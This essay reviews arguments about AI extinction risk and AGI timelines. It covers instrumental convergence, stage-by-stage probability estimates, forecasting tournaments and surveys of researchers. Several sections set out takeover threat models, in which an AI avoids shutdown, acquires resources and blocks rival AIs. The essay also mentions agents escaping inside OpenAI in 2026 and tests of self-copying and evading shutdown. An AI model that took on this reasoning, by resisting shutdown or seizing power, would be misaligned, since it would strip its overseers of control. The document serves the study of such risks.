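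*The Problem* also argues that most possible goals would be very bad for people, so not knowing which one an AI will have is no reason for optimism. Bales and colleagues, following the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, reply that the goals that matter are the ones future systems will actually have, which are constrained by developers' intentions, training data and technical limits. The proportion of bad goals among all possible goals is informative only if training picks from them almost at random. Orthogonality gives no reason to think it does, so the argument has to rely on the comparison with evolution to support that claim.

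### Instrumental convergence and the step to takeover

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things as means to those goals. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI that wants to prove theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs.

*Instrumental Convergence*, on the book's website, derives more of these intermediate aims. An AI probably won't achieve its goals if people shut it down, so it has a reason to survive even without an instinct for self-preservation. More resources and better technology help with most goals. A rival superintelligence might take some of the resources or destroy the AI, so the AI also has a reason to stop people from building one, and perhaps to act before it is ready.

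None of this requires hostility. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people destroy orangutans' habitat without wishing them harm. They also don't think several superintelligences would keep one another in check for humanity's benefit, because a coalition that had divided up the available resources would have the same reason to keep newcomers out.

Instrumental convergence therefore supports the step from misaligned goals to an attempted takeover. It also gives some support to the step from takeover to extinction, because people can interfere with an AI's plans and use resources it could use. According to the draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, Bostrom took the two theses together as reasons to call existential catastrophe the "default outcome" of creating superintelligence.

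Superintelligence might still not bring the other outcomes, for several reasons. The argument that an AI would want the universe undivided assumes that it has open-ended preferences, which no finite amount of resources would satisfy. An AI that wanted a limited result, and cared little about making it slightly more certain, would have much less to gain from a takeover. Eric Drexler, an engineer whom Bales and colleagues discuss, argues that people can build advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind. Carlsmith answers that goals are so useful for complicated tasks that they may emerge in training even if nobody puts them there.

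An argument against one intermediate aim also need not apply to the others. Bales and colleagues cite the legal scholar Peter Salib, who argues that an AI might see self-improvement as dangerous if it couldn't control the goals of its improved successor. That would weaken its reason to improve itself but not its reason to avoid shutdown.

An AI with a motive for taking over would also need the ability to do it. To argue that a superintelligence would have that ability, the book uses the example of the chess engine Stockfish, which will beat any human even though nobody can predict its moves. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI has many advantages, including speed and mathematical ability, and that any one of them would be enough to outperform people quickly.

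A commenter, titotal, objected that Soares had treated the AI's victory as nearly certain without listing it as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human scientific ability is an accident of evolution and far from any natural limit. He cited Go, where AI first beat a professional only about a year before a professional last beat the best AI. He acknowledged that this was a strong hint rather than proof, since a Go program doesn't need data from the physical world.

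### Many routes to disaster

Soares wrote his 2022 post because people kept telling him that his catastrophe seemed to require threading a needle. He thinks survival is the narrow target. His list of what has to go right falls into three groups:

- There must be a way to use AGI that prevents disaster, and a leading organisation must know of it and have the time to carry it out without governments getting in the way.
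- Alignment researchers must see every lethal problem far enough ahead to solve it, much of the time without a real AGI to study.
- The organisation that gets there first must tell true solutions from false ones under heavy pressure, notice warning signs and keep its technology from leaking.

Unlike orthogonality or instrumental convergence, this argument covers every step from superintelligence to human extinction. But it assumes that an unaligned AGI would be lethal, so it can't be evidence for that claim. It does give a reason to think people are less likely to intervene successfully.

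Yudkowsky's criticism of low estimates also applies to multiplying the chances of clearing each hurdle, and Soares accepts it. His hurdles are correlated, mainly through how competent humanity is, and clearing some might make up for failing others, as a very good technical solution might for a badly run organisation. He therefore grants that listing more hurdles can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence.

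This effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose survival requires clearing ten hurdles, and there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent. If competent, humanity has a 95% chance of clearing each hurdle; if not, it has a 45% chance. The average chance of clearing a hurdle is therefore 50%. Treating the hurdles as independent gives a survival chance of 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. The correct figure is about 6%, sixty times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which humanity is competent.

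Soares's pessimism thus depends more on his low opinion of institutions than on the length of his list. He cites the US federal government's ban on private testing during COVID, and doubts that an AI accident would spur people to act if a pandemic did not. He says his whole argument could fail if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else.

### An estimate of 2.6%

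Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger who reviewed the book, thinks the danger is serious but finds near-certainty unjustified. He lists five things that could prevent a catastrophe and gives each a probability on the assumption that the ones before it have failed:

| What might prevent it | Chance that it does | Futures still in danger out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 900 |
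| Ordinary training avoids catastrophic misalignment | 70% | 270 |
| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% | 81 |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 32 |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 26 |

He estimates a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or permanently disempowers everyone, so the figure for extinction alone should be lower. The estimate excludes misuse and other routes, to which he assigns perhaps another 8%. He calls even 2.6% a "totally fucking insane" risk to run. He argues against Yudkowsky and Soares that a 90% chance of failure at each of the five stages still gives only a 59% chance overall. An overall chance of 90% would require an average of about 98% per stage.

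Harms replies stage by stage. He grants that the blogger isn't making the crudest version of the multiple-stage fallacy, since the probabilities are explicitly conditional, but he thinks the blogger hasn't accounted for what the conditions imply. The third stage assumes that ordinary training has already failed. Yet the blogger's reasons for optimism at that stage include directing an AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments, which are much the same methods that are assumed to have failed. Harms would merge the third stage with the one on ordinary training, and on the blogger's numbers the merged stage would have a 91% chance of success.

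Harms later acknowledged that he may have misread the second stage. He had taken it to cover only reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model towards answers that people rate highly), but the blogger probably meant current alignment methods in general. The broader reading weakens some of what Harms wrote about human feedback, but it makes the double counting worse, because the more methods have failed by the end of the second stage, the fewer remain to succeed in the third.

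Harms is harsher about the shutdown stage. For a shutdown to happen, an AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban a technology that already exists, more or less permanently. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about 33%, well short of 60%. He thinks a disaster would more likely lead governments to take over the research and race each other.

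He also objects to counting a possible ban as evidence against the book, because a ban is what Yudkowsky and Soares are asking for. He would use just two stages, whether people build superintelligence and whether things go well if they do, and would count a shutdown after a warning under the first.

It is possible to see how far these objections go by changing the blogger's numbers one after another. The 20% and 10% in this table are only illustrations:

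| Assumption added to those above it | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The blogger's original numbers | 2.6% |
| Someone builds superintelligence | 2.9% |
| Nobody would shut it down | 7.2% |
| Better alignment methods have a 20% chance, not 70% | 19% |
| Ordinary training has a 10% chance, not 70% | 58% |
| The AI can certainly defeat humanity | 72% |

Harms's objections to the structure of the argument raise the estimate from 2.6% to perhaps 20%. An estimate near 99% also requires almost complete pessimism about alignment, which rearranging the stages can't justify. The blogger thinks human trainers have an advantage over evolution because they can plan ahead and train for friendly behaviour in many environments. Harms sees some hope in this, but he doubts that developers will have the foresight to train an AI for technologies that don't exist yet, and he argues that rewarding approval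 teaches it to tell people what they want to hear. He calls this the least tractable of their disagreements.

### Pressures of limited strength

Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, suspects more generally that when people think about AI risk, "any force that isn't zero is taken to be arbitrarily intense". She thinks they may assume that any pressure to build AI agents will soon produce extremely agentic systems, and treat a regulation as worthless if it wouldn't stop every dangerous project. She admits that this may be unfair, but insists that real outcomes usually depend on finite quantities.

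This is a good objection to instrumental convergence as it is usually stated. The thesis explains why an AI would have a reason to seek power, but not how strong that reason would be. There are also pressures against seeking power, since training can penalise attempts to seize it and an AI that tries and fails could lose everything. Whether the AI tries depends on which pressures are stronger, and we can't determine that by listing the advantages of power.

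Other parts of the complaint don't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky treats the strength of the feedback loop in self-improvement as an open question and describes a scenario in which the returns are so poor that the process fizzles out. He and Soares also do not regard regulation as futile, since they want a global ban and cite the protection of the ozone layer as a precedent.

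Their best answer on the remaining points is that superintelligence would make the forces involved stronger. A slight difference between what an AI wants and what people want may hardly matter while the AI is weak, but becomes decisive once it can do nearly anything. Harms adds that companies are pushing for agents that are as effective as possible, and he expects effectiveness to generalise into ambition. These are reasons to think the pressure will be strong, but they don't establish how strong.

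### What a sceptic would have to show

Supporters of the thesis have to prove more at some steps than at others, and they have to prove very little about the first, whether superintelligence will be built. Someone who expects a ban or a scientific barrier to prevent it can accept the whole thesis and still think extinction unlikely.

| Link | What would break it |
|---|---|
| From present methods to misaligned goals | Evidence that training produces goals which remain acceptable when a system has far more power than it had in training |
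| From misaligned goals to an attempted takeover | Evidence that the goals are limited, or that the risk of failure would outweigh the gain |
| From an attempt to a successful takeover | An obstacle common to most routes, or good reason to expect people to notice and stop the AI in time |
| From takeover to extinction | A reason for the AI to leave people alive, which would still allow permanent disempowerment |

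Aligning most superintelligences might not be enough to keep humanity safe. Harms argues that even if the vast majority were aligned, a single power-hungry AI could hold humanity hostage with a weapon capable of killing all existing life. A sceptic must therefore show either that every sufficiently powerful system will be safe or that the safe ones can contain the rest.

Ruling out one weapon does little to lower the chance of a successful takeover, because the AI could try another. An obstacle that affects many plans would lower it much more. The blogger suggests that an AI might need to run experiments it couldn't hide, or that no cheap technology for killing everyone exists. Harms replies that an AI that nobody had caught could have money, human allies and access to laboratories.

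Rejecting near-certainty takes much less evidence than showing that the risk is small. If a sceptic shows that one link has a 30% chance of failing, the probability of extinction given superintelligence can't exceed 70%. Getting it down to 2.6% requires strong evidence at one link or moderate evidence at several. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives an intermediate estimate of about 50% for the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. He disclaims any precision because the most basic disputes about AI remain unresolved. He doesn't expect anyone to resolve them in time, so he wants a pause in development now.

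## The case that extinction probabilities are too unreliable to use

People who have read the same arguments put the chance of catastrophe from superintelligence at from a few percent to near certainty. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard all such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that expressing a guess as a number makes it look like a measurement.

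They are concerned about governments using these forecasts, though they don't mind academics making them or companies using them. A state has to justify its restrictions to people who reasonably disagree. If it limits the open release of AI models, the people who would have benefited from those models suffer a definite loss because of a speculative risk.

### Frequencies, models and judgement

The usual way to support a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing the class takes some judgement, but for car insurance the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. Choosing a class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, notes that no country had left the eurozone by 2015, yet a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from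 an international agreement.

People have tried to estimate the probability of extinction through AI by comparing it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons helps to estimate the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether they will lose control of it.

A reliable model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that AGI needs about as much computation as a human brain and estimate how much that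 is. Even if both guesses were right, they would help predict when AGI will arrive, but not whether people would lose control of it.

That leaves personal judgement, which can deserve trust even when forecasters can't explain it, if they have often been right about similar questions. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that someone with an excellent record on elections would convince nobody if they announced, without evidence, that aliens were about to land. They think AI extinction differs just as much from the questions on which forecasters have built their records.

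### Scoring very small probabilities

A forecaster's track record can also fail to show that they greatly overestimate rare risks. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, so that a one-in-a-million risk is reported as one in a hundred. Assuming true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of beating the second under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

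Those totals assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on the ordinary questions hides the small difference between them. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical wherever the true probability is above 1%, and about a hundred thousand questions are enough with the logarithmic score. If every event has a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions are enough. Even a thousand is far more than the largest tournament on existential risk has included.

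An AI forecaster might be able to answer a thousand questions about rare events, and the results would show whether it tends to exaggerate small probabilities. They wouldn't show that it was right about extinction. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but he says researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to less traditional ones.

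The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock works with, already publishes AI models' estimates of catastrophic risks on a dashboard. Its announcement, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), repeats the press's mistake of presenting Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and a high p(doom) seems to have become a sign of commitment among people who work on AI safety. The forecasting community also overlaps with the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the reasons to expect underestimates because, they argue, people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof.

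Another argument is that scoring rules inflate the estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives a penalty that no later forecasts can offset, so forecasters have a reason to err on the high side. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 0.37%, which is nearly four times the middle value. It's doubtful whether this counts as inflation, though, because 0.37% is the probability those beliefs imply.

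### Planning without a probability of doom

Someone can reject these numbers and still expect AI to transform society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously enough to test for it. But the four theses summarizing their position include no probability of catastrophe.

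They want measurements instead. Most tests of whether AI can do AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify, so they have started giving agents open-ended research projects. Expert reviewers rejected the agents' first papers, and the group plans to repeat the exercise with newer models. It also wants a broad set of defences against AI risks, especially resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover. Resilience is worth having whether the chance of a disaster is 0.1% or 10%, although how much to spend on it may depend on which figure is closer.

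*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, similarly recommends using forecasts of AGI's arrival to structure scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around. Agencies could plan for AGI arriving early without first agreeing on how likely that is, as defence planners do for a conflict over Taiwan. They could also decide in advance what evidence would make them revise their assumptions. Suggested triggers include AI autonomously completing software projects that take several weeks and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

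Sarma and colleagues are less dismissive of forecasting than Narayanan and Kapoor. They think trends in computing power and investment provide evidence about when AGI might arrive, even though the field lacks resolved forecasts to check its methods against. They also complain that a bare probability is of little use to officials, who can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a given policy would change that chance. They would like more forecasts of what happens under different policies.

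A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if people were certain to deflect any threatening asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but it would be a mistake to conclude that nobody needs to deflect asteroids. Someone with a low p(doom) may likewise already be assuming that people will do a lot of work on safety.

Scenario planning still requires some judgment of probability. RAND's planners are supposed to choose scenarios that are plausible as well as consequential, so someone has to decide that early AGI is plausible enough to include and an alien invasion is not.

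### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) said such forecasts are hard to check because the field has "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Later that year, from June to October, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 domain experts and 89 superforecasters to try to get better forecasts despite these problems. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the best exercise of its kind.

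The participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters then debated with other superforecasters and experts with other experts, before the organisers merged the groups for more discussion and new forecasts. Prizes for good written arguments gave participants a reason to try to persuade each other.

The organisers couldn't pay people for being right about 2100, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other participants will say. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute give these median estimates for AI. The expert figures come from the 29 or 30 AI experts who answered.

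| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction, so its figures include scenarios with some survivors. The median probabilities of extinction by 2100 given by AI experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of eight, and individual forecasts differ even more. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

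Months of argument during the tournament changed few minds, and different expectations about AGI explain only part of the gap between superforecasters and experts. In a survey afterwards, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who replied put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the experts put it at 6%. The same people's earlier medians for extinction by AI were 0.225% and 2%, so the assumption reduced the ratio between the groups from about nine to six.

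Some features of the tournament support Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust. The wording of a question can greatly change estimates of small probabilities. A reader of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to a survey of the public in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates by six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee said it was probably smaller for tournament participants, who had thought more about the subject or were used to probabilities, but nobody in the discussion knew how much smaller.

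The quality of the experts is also in doubt. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise in the part of the tournament he saw. He wanted to concentrate on a few crucial disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would pass human level, but the organisers encouraged participants to spread their attention over many questions. The experts who stayed may also have been unusual, because according to another commenter on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

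Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, doesn't settle who is right either. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put extinction by AI at 0.088%, and the best-scoring fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. If this skill goes with accuracy, that is a reason to favour low estimates. But the superforecasters scored better than the experts mainly because they were better at predicting one another, and they form a small community that often discusses forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the published medians would be an obvious starting point in any future tournament, so estimates might converge without any new evidence.

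In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Alexander observed that the two groups gave similar answers wherever there was clear past data, as with global warming and natural plagues, but disagreed on AI, engineered pandemics and global nuclear war, where there was none. We would expect roughly this pattern if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about reference classes.

Alexander still gave the tournament some weight. He lowered his own estimate of extinction by AI from 33% to 20–25%, and joked that he couldn't get it any lower.

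### What the first scores showed

By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Their report on the results, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers AI and climate technology as well as nuclear and biological weapons. Both groups had badly underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, FRI's summary, gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

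| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all the questions, however, the groups were about equally accurate. One reason may be that the experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.6 million tonnes. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. A general tendency to expect rapid change would reduce a forecaster's errors about AI but increase them for carbon capture.

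The correlations between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants who gave a high probability of extinction by AI did about as well as the others on the short-run questions, whose answers could be checked.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend, so their scores also give little reason to defer to them. The median of everybody's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's, but it still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

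These results weaken one piece of advice in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They wrote that anyone who did trust the extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found domain experts to be worse forecasters. In this tournament, the experts did about as well as the superforecasters overall and were closer on AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found the same ordering over a more recent 18-month period. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. But someone who correctly predicts the speed of progress may still be wrong about what a very capable AI would do.

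The organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, also suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that participants failed to agree because they looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where no result could prove them wrong. They report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The difference between long-run and short-run forecasts could also have arisen without bias, since somebody who expects AI to become dangerous only once it far exceeds human ability has no reason to make unusual forecasts about the next two years.

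### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In April and May 2023 FRI tried again with fewer people and a single subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were domain experts worried about AI. The organisers found these experts through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

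The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% during the discussion, and the other group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of the participants who changed their estimates gave reasons unrelated to the discussion. For example, three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said that politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

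The definition of existential catastrophe covered only extinction and a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous wouldn't count.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. So the organisers asked participants to look for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring the two sides closer together. The best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48,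 or by about 5%.

That sounds hopeless, but the low figure is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic at 1%, and both think there is a 20% chance that the test will find these abilities. These invented numbers show how they might react:

| Result of the test | Worried person | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities found (20% likely) | 40% | 3% | 37 |
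| Abilities not found (80% likely) | 15% | 0.5% | 14.5 |
| Average over both results | 20% | 1% | 19 |

Either result would change the gap considerably, but the average gap afterwards would be the same as the gap before. A consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to raise or lower their estimate on average, so the average gap can't shrink when two people agree on how likely each result is. It can shrink only if they also disagree about the near future, and experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about short-term developments in AI. The 5% figure therefore doesn't rule out a result that would bring the two sides together.

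The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities might persuade them. The agents that escaped inside OpenAI in 2026 come closer to such a demonstration than the arguments the sceptics heard in 2023.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a large fall in population or in human wellbeing, the worried group's median probability was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

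### The number implied by a decision

The obvious reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government has to choose some policy, and any policy makes sense only for some range of probabilities. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 billion and would halve the risk of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. The measure would break even at a risk of 0.2%. A government that cares only about expected costs and rejects the measure is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if no official ever states a figure.

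Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on the probability of extinction multiplied by the size of the loss. They argue that if extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, even a tiny probability justifies any sacrifice, and a 1% risk to billions of people could seem to justify stopping AI development. They recommend measures that are useful even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay asked whether the measures should also be useful if the risk is high, since Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say nobody knows how large it is.

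They also expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk, although they say nobody can estimate that risk. Predicting an increase is a weaker claim than giving a percentage, since people can know that seat belts save lives without knowing how often cars crash. But it still needs evidence, and past frequencies and tested models are as scarce here as they are for p(doom).

Often the exact number matters less than which side of a threshold it falls on. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament asked experts and superforecasters to divide an extra $10,000 between existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Precision matters more for the $100 billion measure, because the tournament's estimates fall on both sides of the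 0.2% threshold.

### Which forecasts anyone can score

Waiting until 2100 would hardly help decide between the tournament's extinction estimates. No one could check them after an extinction, and Alexander pointed out that if humanity survives, people who said 3% and people who said 0.4% will both look right. Someone who began by trusting the two groups equally should then raise their confidence in the superforecasters, who gave the lower estimate, only from 50% to 50.7%.

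The next set of tournament questions, which resolve in 2030, will be more informative. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. Someone who trusted both groups equally on this question should give the experts 90% of the weight if he has, but the superforecasters only 52% if he hasn't.

Narayanan and Kapoor are happy for governments to use forecasts of such milestones, but they warn that a question precise enough to score may no longer measure anything important. The forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that forecast because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams, but they didn't think passing exams showed that AI could replace workers.

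| Question | When anyone can check |
|---|---|
| Will AI reach a given score on a test? | Within months or a few years |
| Will AI match people at most work? | When it happens, if forecasters agreed on the threshold beforehand |
| Is AI speeding up AI research? | As it happens, mostly from records inside AI companies |
| Does training produce misaligned goals? | Now for existing systems, but for superintelligence only once it exists |
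| Would misaligned superintelligence kill everyone? | Only if someone builds it |

A good record on the upper rows is a reason to trust someone's forecast of when AI will reach a given level, and that forecast is one factor in the probability of extinction. But two people can reach the same probability of extinction if one thinks superintelligence is unlikely but deadly and the other thinks it is certain but less dangerous. Their records on AI progress could show who is right about its arrival, but would provide almost no evidence about how dangerous it would be.

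## When AI will match people at most work

The best-known forecasts of AI's general ability have central dates from 2027 to 2116. The dates vary partly because forecasters are predicting different events. AI that outperforms every worker at every job is much harder to achieve than AI that can replace one company's programmers. Their methods also differ. Surveys collect opinions from people who know the field, forecasting sites pool predictions of when AI will pass a list of tests, and trend models extend a measured quantity until it reaches a level the modeller considers high enough.

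### Two dates from one survey

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Of the people they contacted, 15% took part.

One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent paired three years with the probabilities that HLMI would exist by then. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. In the 2022 survey, it had reached 50% in 2060.

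Another question concerned full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The average forecast probability didn't reach 50% until 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to justify, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to do every job or come close. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not employers adopted it.

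Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about full automation had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. They may also have pictured more physical work, or taken adoption into account despite the instructions. That last mistake is easy to make. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues describe the full-automation date as requiring economic deployment, which the question explicitly excluded.

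The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't specific to one sample. The published HLMI date of 2047 gives equal weight to two versions of the question. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. The 50% point was 34 years away for the first half (about 2057) and 17 years away for the second (about 2040).

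This suggests that most AI researchers don't have a settled date in mind and that their answers depend heavily on how a question is worded. The survey is better evidence that opinion has changed than of when HLMI will arrive. The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, after moving by only one year in the previous six, even though the questions stayed nearly the same.

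The researchers also answered questions about extinction, with a different wording for different people:

| Possible cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

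Losing control is one of the ways AI advances could lead to such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet its median was twice as high. No one contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one wording, but the wordings were assigned at random, so the groups should have given compatible answers. None of the three medians is an estimate of extinction alone, and none is conditional on HLMI arriving. On a separate question that was conditional on HLMI, the median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with extinction as the example, was 5% and the mean was 9%.

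### A panel with a more exact threshold

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the panel's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it can cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This definition leaves out the manual work that HLMI includes, and doesn't require the AI to be cheaper than people.

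The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that the panel recognises AGI this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives an unconditional chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians may come from different people. The dates are also for when the panel agrees that AGI exists, which could be some time after the system is built.

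### Lists of tests on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus needs questions that a moderator can settle without judging what intelligence is, so its best-known AGI questions ask when a single system will pass every test on a list. The easier list, for "weakly general" AI, includes a text-based Turing test, a test of interpreting ambiguous pronouns, mathematics at school-leaving level and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder list includes a two-hour Turing test with sceptical judges, assembling a complicated model car from its instructions, and high scores on exam questions and programming problems.

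The hardest test therefore determines the date. An AI that could do most office work but couldn't assemble a model car would not count. As with the site's exam-based parity question, a system might also pass every test and still be unable to replace workers.

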